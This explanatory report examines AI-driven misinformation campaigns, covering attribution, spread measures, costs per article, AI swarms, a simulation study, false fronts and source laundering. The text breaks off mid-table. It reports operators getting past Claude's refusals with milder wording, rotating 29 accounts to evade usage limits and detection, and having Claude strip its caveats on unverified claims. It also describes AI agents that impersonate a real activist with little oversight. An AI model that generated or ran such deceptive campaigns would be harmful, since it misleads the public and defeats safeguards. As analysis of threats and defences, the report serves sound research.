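# AI-driven misinformation campaigns whose harm is widely spread and whose origin is hard to trace

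## What it means for harm to be diffuse and hard to attribute

AI-driven misinformation campaigns are organised efforts to mislead the public in which AI models do work that once needed a staff, such as drafting articles, inventing journalists to sign them, and running the accounts that share them. State institutions, firms and individuals have all run such campaigns. Redress is difficult because the damage is often spread in small amounts across many victims, who often cannot find out who is responsible.

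In the following invented case, the harm is both diffuse and hard to attribute. A website that looks like a regional newspaper reports that a mid-sized savings bank has been hiding losses on loans to the finance minister's family. No such loans exist. Several thousand people share the story within a week. Some savers break their fixed-term deposits early and pay a penalty of about €40 each. The bank puts extra staff on its phone lines and offers a slightly higher interest rate for a month to hold on to deposits. Two press officers at the ministry spend three days on denials, and the minister's pensions bill meets more hostility than it otherwise would have. The journalist named as the article's author does not exist, the site's owner registered it through a privacy service, and the site is gone after two weeks. No saver will hire a lawyer over €40. The bank has lost enough to sue, but it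 does not know whom to sue and could not prove how many of that week's withdrawals the article caused.

### The basic terms

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who passes it on. Disinformation is misinformation that somebody makes or spreads to deceive. The same text can therefore be disinformation when one person shares it and only misinformation when another does. Whoever published the bank story was spreading disinformation, but a worried uncle who means well and forwards it to his family is spreading misinformation.

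An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it or what they want. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines such operations as covert or deceptive efforts to influence a target audience. This definition covers true content as well as false. It also covers operations that persuade nobody. Some aim to stir up people who already agree, and others only to draw attention away from an awkward subject.

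Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is Meta's term for accounts that pretend to be independent while acting together under common direction. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) describes it as groups of accounts and pages "working together to mislead people about who they are". Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, is stricter, requiring that false identities be central to the operation and that the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta applies the rule regardless of content or ideology. One person who shares the bank story through ten invented neighbours may well break it, but ten real neighbours who share the story under their own names do not, however wrong it is.

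Two of these definitions depend on intent, which outsiders can rarely establish. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Disinformation* that people who manipulate a social network use the same posts, shares and endorsements as everyone else, so there is usually no direct way to verify their intent. They propose building a case instead by asking whether the posts contain claims made with little care for evidence, whether the accounts are what they pretend to be, whether they act together, and whether anyone discloses the arrangement. Each clue can have an innocent explanation. Careless claims are common in mainstream debate, thousands of strangers can post the same thing within an hour of a news event, and people under repressive governments have good reason to hide their names.

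An AI company can sometimes identify a misinformation campaign from evidence that the public cannot see. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a single operator in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh who used 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce false Bengali-language news. The operator's communications included the sentence "no one knows the news is fake." Viewers of the resulting videos could not see that sentence, but Anthropic could because the operator's software sent its requests to the company's service. If the operator had downloaded an open-weight model, which anyone can run privately without the developer seeing how it is used, Anthropic would have had no requests to read.

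### Two properties that come apart

Harm is diffuse when it falls on many victims, each of whom loses little or cannot prove the loss. It is hard to attribute when nobody can show what caused it or who was behind it. These properties have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other, but they are easy to confuse when a case has both, as the bank story does.

The harm from a campaign can be diffuse even when its source is known. Anthropic traced about 70 fabricated news websites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency that appears to have sold influence-as-a-service, meaning it ran influence campaigns for paying clients. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, aimed at readers on six continents. It took legitimate journalists' reporting, rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, and published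 the results under the names of invented journalists. Most of the articles drew little visible engagement, so the harm was probably small, and it was spread across readers and newsrooms in many countries. None of them lost enough to justify suing the firm.

The harm can also be concentrated on one person. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated appeared online with a false accusation of misconduct against James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia. Talarico was the one obvious victim, and he had every reason to pursue the matter. If nobody had found the Russian link, the harm would have been hard to attribute but still not diffuse.

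### Model, operator and sponsor

Attribution means establishing where a campaign comes from, at one or more of three levels. The model is the AI system that produced the content, the operator is the person or firm that runs the campaign day to day, and the sponsor is the government, party or client that orders or pays for it. Each level needs its own evidence, though newspapers tend to treat them as one, as in "Russia made a fake video".

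Identifying the model used in a campaign does little to identify the person who used it. For *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), Icard, Vuichard and colleagues collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites belonging to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation. Their tests supported an earlier finding that the operators had used models of the Llama 3 family, and also pointed to models of the Mistral family. This is useful for building detectors, but it does not identify a suspect, because a model family has many users and the developer of a downloadable model keeps no record of what they do with it. Even a developer that finds the account responsible may not learn who is behind it. In Kenya, one user had Claude write batches of exactly 50 posts that were meant to pass for spontaneous public opinion, many of them praising the energy minister. Anthropic had the account and could read the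 instructions, but still did not learn who the person was.

Linking an operator to a sponsor is hard for a different reason. Sponsors give orders in private conversations and pay by bank transfer, which doesn't necessarily leave a trace in the published content. Anthropic located the Bangladeshi operator in a particular district and found that the operator's output uniformly favoured the Awami League, but it found no proof that the party had directed or funded the work. With LKM Company, it saw signs of clients who had a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but it could not confirm who they were.

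Knowing who benefits from a campaign does not establish who ran it. An unpaid enthusiast, a contractor hoping to be noticed and a paid agent might all publish the same praise of the same party, so investigators cannot distinguish them by the praise alone. EUvsDisinfo, the European Union diplomatic service's project on disinformation, accounts for this uncertainty in its classification of channels. Three of its categories cover official state channels, state-controlled outlets and state-linked ones. A fourth covers channels that systematically align with a state but that investigators cannot necessarily attribute to it.

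Proving who sponsored a campaign takes documents or evidence of funding. Anthropic linked one campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to United Arab Emirates officials with high confidence. It had found a master instruction file that named senior Emirati officials as the intended recipients of the work, and it found that the user funded the accounts that spread the content. Few outsiders see such material, and Pamment and Smith's attribution framework sorts evidence partly by how accessible it is. The overall record reflects this limited access. The EU diplomatic service's fourth report on foreign information manipulation, as summarized by the Social Science Research Council, attributes 29% of documented incidents to Russia and 6% to China. Beyond that share, both states outsource to covert networks, which preserves their deniability.

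### From the campaign to the loss

If investigators found the author of the bank story and had invoices as evidence, the bank would know whom to sue but would still have to show that the article caused its losses. Linking a campaign to its effects is a different kind of attribution from tracing it to its source, and success at one does not bring success at the other.

Measuring the harm from a campaign requires knowing what would have happened without it. Suppose a campaign publishes a false article about a bank, and 300 savers close their accounts that week, compared with 220 in an ordinary week. The bank might blame the article for the 80 extra closures, but if a rival raised its interest rates the same week, some of those savers may have left for the better rate. Even if the campaign did cause all 80, the bank could not tell which customers left because of it, so it might be able to prove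 the total but not any individual loss.

Real campaigns usually work on grievances that already exist, which further complicates attribution. Renée DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, discusses Chinese accounts that joined the American argument over data centres. Many Americans were already worried about electricity prices, grid capacity and water use, and in her words China "didn't manufacture that opposition." If a town then refuses a permit for a data centre, it would be very hard to say how much of the refusal, if any, the accounts caused.

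Some misinformation campaigns have effects that are relatively easy to trace. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts, used Facebook to organise a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Goldstein and colleagues cite this as an example, since the protests would not have taken place without the company. They also cite the Soviet claim that the US government created HIV in a laboratory, which 27% of African Americans still believed according to a 2005 study. That example is weaker because the survey shows that the belief was widespread but does not distinguish people who believed it because of the Soviet campaign from people who distrusted the government for other reasons.

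Researchers can also measure a campaign's effects when they already know who is responsible. In Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026), Dean Jackson interviews two members of a Clemson University team that followed Storm-1516's fabricated stories about the Ukrainian president through social media and into Google searches. The campaign's name and allegiance were already known, and the team measured how much it changed what people searched for. That change is an effect, but it does not establish that anyone suffered a loss.

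### The Breakout Scale

Because effects are so hard to trace, investigators often measure instead how far a campaign has spread beyond its own accounts, which they can observe on the day they find it. Ben Nimmo's 2020 Brookings paper *The Breakout Scale* proposes a standard measure with six categories. It uses only data that other researchers can see and check. The right-hand column below applies each category to the invented bank story.

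| Category | How far the content has spread | The bank story at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Members of a single savers' group on Facebook share it |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | The same savers also post it on Telegram, or Facebook groups for parents and football fans take it up |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | People with no connection to the bank meet it on TikTok, X and Facebook |
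| Four | Beyond social media, into mainstream media | A national newspaper reports the rumour |
| Five | Amplification by celebrities, candidates or other high-profile people | An opposition candidate repeats it at a rally |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Parliament opens an inquiry, or a post urges readers to attack a branch |

Anthropic put the Kenyan posts in Category One, LKM Company's websites in Category Two and the Bangladeshi videos in Category Three. A rating on this scale can have little to do with audience. The videos were placed in Category Three because they appeared on multiple channels across several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they had reached anyone beyond those channels.

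The scale does not measure harm either. A rumour that stays in Category Two could cause a run on a small bank if the one community it reaches consists of the bank's depositors. The scale is also better suited to campaigns that seek a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a broader framework for operations that work through personal relationships and don't need wide exposure. One such operation, which Anthropic linked to an Iranian opposition group, rated only Category Two, though it had an AI agent study roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with his contacts in his name.

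### From troll farms to language models

The campaigns that made this subject famous relied on human labour. According to Swed and Giemza's *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns*, Russia flooded Ukraine with mass-produced disinformation in 2014, and for the 2016 US election it used hundreds of workers at a "troll farm" in St Petersburg to run fake accounts. DiResta, who studied the output of this troll farm, the Internet Research Agency, describes its work as a guest on the podcast episode *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025). It hired people in their twenties and gave each a narrow part to play, such as a black woman of a certain age or a young right-winger. The workers got the slang wrong, so they began copying material from real Americans, at one point putting their own logos on memes from the conservative group Turning Point USA. This copying gave investigators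 another way to find them.

Language models seemed likely to remove both weaknesses. DiResta and others with early access to OpenAI's GPT-3 were warning of this from 2020, and in October 2021 a workshop of 30 specialists met to discuss it, which led to the forecast that Goldstein and colleagues published in January 2023. They expected models to cut the cost of producing propaganda, which would draw in more propagandists, favour firms that work for hire and make large campaigns easier to run. Models could also write each post differently, so investigators would lose the copied text that had exposed so many operations. The group called the exercise inherently speculative, but had high confidence that propagandists would find the models useful. One member, Micah Musser, concluded in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) that even a fairly unreliable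 model could be worth using. Icard and colleagues note that investigators have since documented the use of language models in influence operations at scale, but DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) still treats the effect on public opinion as an open question.

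## How AI models produce a campaign

An AI-driven campaign goes through much the same stages as one run from a troll farm: finding material, rewriting it to suit a political brief, inventing authors and pictures, scheduling the posts and checking how they did. AI models now do much of this work, and they fail in different ways from the staff they replace.

In September 2026, Anthropic described a Bangladeshi operation in which one person automated nearly the whole process of producing a campaign. The operator's program, fake_news_3.py, sent requests directly to Claude, and each request returned a batch of 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 picture descriptions. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 picture descriptions, or about 100 batches. The operator rotated through 29 accounts to avoid usage limits and detection. The text then passed through cloud-storage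 folders, was turned into audio and video, and was queued for publication. The operator said the output was for a continuous cycle of livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, aimed at rural Awami League supporters with limited literacy.

### Source material

Many operators now feed other people's reporting to a model, whereas troll-farm workers had to follow the news themselves or copy people who did. The fake news site Malaysia Pulse, part of a platform that Anthropic linked to the Istanbul technology company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, collected real Malaysian articles and had Claude rewrite them several times. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, gave Claude Romanian and Moldovan news, polling data and opposition social media posts, which it turned into Russian-language articles.

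AI models probably save the most labor at this stage in translation, since a troll farm would have needed a translator for each language. Iranian state-aligned operators turned government intelligence bulletins into material in six languages, including Urdu, Malay and Spanish, and planned to work in 20.

AI rewriting can leave traces of the source. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the network-analysis firm Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) describe a network of 11 websites and 16 social media accounts that they call Falsos Amigos. The network, very likely based in China, published AI summaries and translations of articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN and obscured their origin, but some thumbnail images still carried CGTN's logo.

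The Bangladeshi operator avoided this problem by having Claude make up the news, but anyone who checks a made-up story will find nothing to support it. Claude sometimes flagged this lack of support. In a Russian state-media operation, it marked claims as unverified, but the operator told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed, so the audience never saw the warnings.

### Rewriting to a political brief

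Operators can send a model the same file of instructions with every request, whereas a human propagandist has to try to stick to the day's talking points, with an editor to catch lapses. In the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, operators used a master instruction file to give the model the same mission across hundreds of sessions. People who work from a shared file don't need to coordinate, or even to know each other.

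The brief for a campaign can be crude. The Bangladeshi operator wanted stories that were "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers to understand. The resulting stories accused the Awami League's opponents of being foreign agents and of promoting Taliban-style government.

Operators also use models to manage human writers. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic produced pro-Russian content for a radio station in Bangui and used Claude to write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator then scored the staff's articles and asked Claude which employees to keep and which to fire.

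Safety training sometimes leads a model to refuse requests at this stage. Claude refused when the operator asked it to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants to provoke action by the security forces. It also refused several requests from the Malaysian platform's operators, in one case after identifying a document as material for political defamation. Both campaigns' operators settled for milder wording and continued, so the refusals limited the campaigns' content but didn't stop them.

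Other failures come from carelessness. The Falsos Amigos summaries were full of flowery phrases and emojis, and articles on the Russia-linked CopyCop websites included some of the instructions given to the model.

### Invented authors and pictures

Operators who invent a columnist can now generate a portrait instead of stealing a photograph whose original somebody might find. Spamouflage, a pro-China operation that Meta attributed to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, has used generated portraits for its accounts, and in 2023 it promoted videos with AI-generated newsreaders. The Iranian opposition network that impersonated an activist on Telegram also made a new avatar for each article promoting its leader's programme. It animated these avatars, gave them Persian voices and styled them to look like ordinary Iranians.

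An AI-generated person is harder to keep convincing once they move, speak or appear twice. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found some Spamouflage presenters whose lips and bodies were out of sync with their words. They also found the same face used for an X user's profile picture and for the narrator of a video. Falsos Amigos made a logo with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E and left the image's web address, which included part of the logo's description, in a page's source code.

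Claude could only describe pictures, so the Bangladeshi operator depended on a second model to make them. Anthropic thinks the operator probably took Claude's descriptions to another company's image generator. If so, that company also had a chance to notice the operation, though it would have seen only the pictures and not the accompanying stories.

### Scheduling and monitoring

Troll farms posted using people working in shifts or simple scripts that ran at fixed times. Models contribute to posting mainly by writing better software. The Bangladeshi operator had a second program that queued videos on YouTube using an outside service that runs code automatically. Anthropic's report describes the videos as queued a month ahead in one place and "months" ahead in another. Nobody has to be awake when the videos appear, but videos made a month earlier can't take recent events into account, so a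 false story about a minister will look odd if the minister has since resigned.

The Malaysian platform, which ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X, was more flexible because the user could set how many artificial views each target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account.

Operators used to monitor campaigns by counting likes and writing reports for the client. The Malaysian operators had Claude build dashboards to do this, and one showed figures in the millions for a senior official's account. Anthropic could not verify these figures, which measured engagement from the platform's own fake accounts. A client could see them rise even if no more real people saw the content. Anthropic describes no use of audience reactions by the Bangladeshi operator, whose program kept requesting the same batch in the same format.

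### What an article costs

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about four characters in English. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens. Suppose an operator gives a model one such page with 500 tokens of instructions and, on the first try, gets back a usable article of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 650 English words. If the model does no extra reasoning before it answers and the operator gets no discount, the 3,000 input tokens cost 0.6 cents and the 1,000 output tokens cost 1 cent at the price of Claude Sonnet 5.5, a total of 1.6 cents.

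The comparison assumes a writer who earns $10 an hour and rewrites two articles an hour, which comes to $5 per article. That pay rate is a guess and would be lower in many countries. The table uses these assumptions and current prices from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of one article | Articles for the writer's $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0008 | 6,250 |
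| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.016 | about 310 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.032 | about 155 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.064 | about 80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.08 | about 60 |

These ratios overstate the savings if someone reads the articles before they go out. Three minutes of checking at $10 an hour costs 50 cents, about 30 times as much as the text from Claude Sonnet 5.5, which brings the total to about 52 cents, or a tenth of the writer's price. The wage makes little difference to this ratio because it affects the price of both the writing and the checking. On these figures, the model is still cheaper as long as more than about one draft in ten is usable, assuming that the writer's own work needs no checking. This fits Musser's conclusion about unreliable models. Checking is now the main expense, so operators can save most of their remaining costs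 by skipping it, which explains the leaked instructions and stray logos.

The Bangladeshi operation would have cost very little at these prices. Bengali usually takes more tokens than English, so this estimate uses 2,000 input tokens and a generous 15,000 output tokens for each batch. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a batch costs about 15 cents and the 100 known batches about $15. The pictures would probably have cost more than the text. OpenAI charges $30 per million output tokens for its newest image models, so 1,500 pictures at an assumed 1,000 tokens each would cost $45. The operator may have used other models and paid other prices, but one person could probably have easily afforded the text and pictures.

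Further price cuts will hardly matter to operators. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut the price of the cheapest GPT-5.6 model by roughly 80% in July 2026. Even before the cut, generating an article with that model cost less than a cent.

Generating text is only part of the cost of a campaign. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* when discussing experiments in which small models on ordinary computers produced political posts cheaply. They argue that effective campaigns still depend on local networks, where human partners supply access to accounts, knowledge of the local language and culture, and the credibility of an established identity. Lower token prices do little to reduce the cost of this help.

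### Better, or only cheaper?

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy examined nine documented influence campaigns and found that the campaigns had become faster and bigger, but that their content was poor. They concluded in November 2025 that many researchers' early expectation that generative AI would make influence operations more convincing had been largely overstated. Typical faults were bad grammar, garbled text, profile pictures that still carried an AI tool's watermark, and websites built from generic templates. One set of YouTube channels praised India in synthetic voices that did not sound much like the celebrities they imitated, who included Arnold Schwarzenegger and Oprah Winfrey.

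In *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, Two Six Technologies infers that the people behind some pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X are probably using AI to improve their content, not to produce more of it. The firm trained machine-learning models to find accounts that automated their posts or misrepresented who ran them, and compared their behaviour in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Over that period, the accounts' output halved. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. The median number of languages per pro-Russian account rose from two to six. Both groups posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian accounts stopped posting for a long stretch each day, consistent with a person sleeping.

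Two Six sells this kind of analysis and invites readers to request its full report, so a finding that adversaries are becoming more sophisticated helps its business. Graphika sells similar services, so its conclusion that the danger was overstated runs against its own interest and is a little more credible as a result.

The two firms also measured different things. Graphika judged the content of campaigns that investigators had already exposed, often because of the mistakes it lists, so its sample probably leaves out the most careful operators. Two Six measured behaviour on a single platform and did not test whether the posts were well written or persuasive. An account can post in six languages and write badly in all of them, and an operator can slow its posting just by changing the scheduling software. Two Six's detection models had an average precision of 86%, so about one in seven of the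 accounts they flagged was flagged wrongly.

There is fair evidence that AI has made campaigns cheaper and extended them to more languages, and some evidence that fake accounts now behave more like people. The evidence that AI has improved the writing is weak. Wack and colleagues, cited in Schroeder and Lutscher's paper, studied a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI. Their survey experiment detected no loss of credibility, which suggests that the model's writing was about as good as what it replaced.

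### What an AI swarm would add

In the campaigns described so far, people decide what to do next. An AI swarm would make many of those decisions itself. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memory, coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to engagement and other responses, need minimal human oversight, and can work across platforms.

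To spread the invented bank story from the previous section, a conventional operation would publish the article and share it from fake accounts. A swarm might include a persona posing as a retired teacher, who chats in a local savers' group for six months before mentioning that her branch was oddly crowded that morning. Other personas would repeat the remark in their own words. If people ignored the rumour about the minister's family but replied to one about withdrawal limits, the swarm would switch to withdrawal limits without being instructed to.

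The table compares the definition with two operations that Anthropic reported. The Iranian opposition network is the closest of its cases to a swarm.

| Condition | Bangladeshi operation | Iranian opposition network |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identities and memory | None reported | Yes. A shared AI agent kept long-term memory files |
| Shared aim, varied content | Partly. One party line, with new stories in each batch | Yes. One playbook, with content adjusted to each audience |
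| Real-time adaptation | None reported. Videos waited in a queue | Partly. The agent held live conversations, but Anthropic reports no automatic change of tactics |
| Minimal human oversight | Yes, after the initial set-up | Partly. The agent could work without a person directing each session, but a committee approved content |
| Several platforms | Yes | Yes |

The Bangladeshi operation needed less supervision than the Iranian one but was much less like a swarm. Schroeder and Lutscher separate these qualities using four levels. At the first level, people use models to write content, and at the second, they direct a set of distinct AI personas. At the third, the agents adjust their messages and targets with less supervision, and at the fourth, they also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The Bangladeshi operation belongs at the first level despite its automation, and the Iranian network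 is probably at the second.

The rest of the swarm paper is largely a forecast that one operator could run thousands of personas, map social networks to find receptive communities, test wording in millions of small experiments, and stay in a community long enough to change its language and habits. Schroeder and colleagues say the resulting harms depend on how platforms and governments respond. As of October 2026, they found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale, and they expected mixed teams of people and AI to come first. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a system that would profile users and tailor messages to them on a large scale, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign.

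Simulations partly support the forecast. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control. It is less clear that coordination makes them more persuasive. In the experiment reported in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026), AI agents received the same number of hostile messages from either one source or four, and the four sources had no reliable advantage. Because the audience was not human, this is only weak evidence against the idea that several apparently independent voices persuade better than one.

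### The IO Factory simulation

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a whole campaign on an artificial social network. Three of the researchers also co-wrote the swarm paper. The network had 10,000 AI-driven users, called civilians, and 1,000 accounts that worked for the campaign, guided by a hidden manager. The campaign had ten phases: reconnaissance, narrative design, infrastructure, content production, laundering, integration, amplification, absorption, adaptation and evaluation. In the adaptation phase, the manager reviewed progress and could send the campaign back to an earlier phase.

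Each civilian had a score from 0 to 10 for an attitude, such as trust in public institutions. When a civilian saw a post, an AI judge rated its relevance, persuasiveness and direction, and how confident the judge was in that reading. A fixed formula then adjusted the score by multiplying the judge's ratings by the civilian's trust in the source, a personal weight, a discount for posts the civilian had already seen, and a rate set for the topic.

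The researchers ran each simulation once with the campaign and once without it, and called the difference in how far the average score moved "directional lift". If the score rose from 5.00 to 5.20 with the campaign and to 5.07 without it, the lift would be 0.13. Over 13 matched pairs of runs, the lift was 0.130 for trust in Russia and 0.132 for support for eating insects. In a separate set of 13 pairs, the campaign tried to reduce trust in public institutions, and the lift was 0.336. All three results were statistically significant. The team also ran the system with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign accounts to show that it worked at that size.

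Olejnik and colleagues state that these figures do not estimate real-world persuasion. The formula moved a civilian's score whenever the judge found a post relevant and persuasive enough. This built in the assumption that people respond to such posts, so the simulation could not test whether they do. The paper names only one model, Gemma 4 31B, for these runs, which suggests that the same model wrote and judged the posts. The campaign was also unusually dense, with one account in eleven belonging to it and about half of the civilians interacting with at least one of its accounts. By contrast, Two Six found between 5,000 and 11,000 active inauthentic accounts for each of Russia and China across all of X.

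The simulation is more useful for comparing ways of measuring a campaign, because it records every step from a post to a change in someone's score. Attitudes to Russia and to eating insects moved by almost the same amount, but civilians wrote about Russia nearly three times as often. Someone who judged the two campaigns by how much people talked about them would have wrongly concluded that the Russia campaign had changed attitudes far more.

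## How the origin of a campaign is hidden or lost

The IO Factory simulation recorded every step of its campaign. Real campaigns leave only partial records, and their origin can be hidden or lost in three ways. Somebody may hide it on purpose. The work may be split among so many people that each knows only a small part of it. Or nobody may have planned a campaign, and the falsehoods come from people seeking advertising income, users who believe what they share, or chatbots that make mistakes. The difference matters because an investigator could search indefinitely for a sponsor who doesn't exist.

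### False fronts

A false front is an organisation or person that looks independent but that somebody else secretly controls. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns that relied on false fronts. OpenAI named the Russian campaign Dark Clark and the Iranian one Bogus Bylines.

The Dark Clark operation used a front called the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. The operators worked from Russia and ran the centre through an invented person called Mia Clark. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes how "Clark" hired researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work. OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many containing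 original research. The evidence suggested that the researchers did not know they were working for a Russian operation.

A front organisation is more convincing with honest staff than with invented ones. A journalist who rang the centre could have reached a real researcher, who would have truthfully described real work and named Mia Clark as the employer. The staff could not reveal the centre's purpose because they did not know it. Its subject, the Indian diaspora, probably helped too, because it has no obvious connection with the operators' main aim of damaging Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. By comparison, the International Burke Institute, a supposed Israeli think tank that OpenAI had exposed in August, relied on copied research and false author credits.

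OpenAI called the centre the "most complex attempt to run a front identity" it had seen in two and a half years of disrupting such operations, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Most of that complexity came from the human operators, who used ChatGPT to translate and edit, write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and above all write reports for their superiors.

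Those reports also describe the operators using the name of a real institution as a disguise. The operators said they had posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools instructions to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Some schools apparently complied and sent back photographs. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet covered one such event, a Polish outlet wrote about it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban for people who profess support for Bandera.

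By that point, a fact-checker could have confirmed that a school had held the event. The deception was about who had asked for it, which readers in Poland had no way to discover. It is less certain how much the operators had to do with the event. OpenAI confirmed that the articles existed, but the main evidence that the operators wrote to the schools is their own reports, and OpenAI found that they sometimes claimed credit for events they had not caused.

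The Iranian operators behind Bogus Bylines invented seven journalists, supposedly from Western countries, and offered their work to outlets that already had readers. ChatGPT helped them polish long articles and write pitches to editors. Nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, and they became more frequent after the US-Iran war began. The outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Some of the articles were republished copies, which hides the origin further because a reader who looks for the source of a copy finds another outlet and may stop there.

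Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar operation would have struggled to do this a few years ago. One of the seven posted on the American site Daily Kos, but in a community section that anyone can join and where staff do not review posts before publication, so appearing there is no test of an article's quality. The Middle East Monitor is a better example, if its editors reviewed what they ran. NBC News counted at least 21 articles on its site by four of the invented authors.

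"Ervin B. Hoskins" claimed to be an American freelance writer, but Instagram's public account information placed him in Iran. An editor who checked it would have had good reason to question his identity. Discovering that Hoskins was fake would still not have revealed who created him. OpenAI thought the activity resembled the work of a commercial firm for hire, but could not identify the firm.

### Making one source look like several

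Source laundering means passing a claim through other outlets or invented authors so that it seems to come from an independent source. In the invented bank story, the fake newspaper might publish its article and a Telegram channel post a summary without a link. A finance blog might then write that "several channels" are reporting losses at the bank, and the newspaper might run a second article quoting the blog. A saver who searched for the story would find three outlets that agree, all relying on the same fabricated article.

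Anthropic found that Russian state-media staff were using Claude to help hide how few sources their claims had. A former editor of Sputnik Moldova had articles published on its Telegram channel and through RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency. A network of Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated them, so the outlets appeared to confirm one another. The editor also amplified fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. A contractor who wrote Spanish-language articles for Sputnik also supplied content to a supposedly independent Telegram channel, which presented the Kremlin's views as local commentary. Sputnik's ownership is well known, but a reader who distrusted Sputnik might still believe a story that appeared in five other places.

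The Iranian state bodies that Anthropic investigated had more to hide, because they wanted to conceal the state's involvement entirely. An operator at one of them, the culture ministry's Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, told Claude that the role of its cultural attachés was "not to be the narrator, but the director". With Claude's help, the operators made posts look like the work of foreign writers or independent news sources, and made hashtag campaigns look as though ordinary citizens had started them. A command room in a Mashhad seminary ran a "content factory" called Manjanegh, or Catapult, where dozens of activists reissued the Iranian security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to those services. They then paid to spread this material across more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

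During the 2026 war, the operator of a third Iranian body, the Bina Cultural Observatory, attributed false claims to the American research institutions CSIS, Brookings and RAND to make them seem authoritative. This is riskier than inventing an institute, since a real one can publicly deny the claims, but readers already know the name. The operator of the United Arab Emirates campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood similarly copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation and published state-written human rights reports under its name.

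The simplest way to launder an article is to delete the credit line. Malaysia Pulse, the fake news site on the Malaysian platform, took articles from China's Xinhua and CGTN and Russia's Sputnik, removed the references to state media and presented the articles as independent Malaysian reporting. If a model also rewrites the text, searching for a distinctive sentence may no longer find the original.

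### When the work passes through many hands

Even without these disguises, a campaign's origin can become unclear because the work is split among several parties. A client pays a contractor, the contractor uses an AI supplier's model to write the posts, a social media platform carries them, and real people share them. Each party deals with one or two of the others and can truthfully, or at least plausibly, deny knowing the rest.

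| Party | What they can know | What they can deny |
|---|---|---|
| Client | What they ordered and paid for | Asking for fake accounts or false claims, if the contract mentions only "monitoring" or "outreach" |
| Contractor | The orders, the accounts and the content | Running the campaign, if they sell access to a tool that customers operate themselves |
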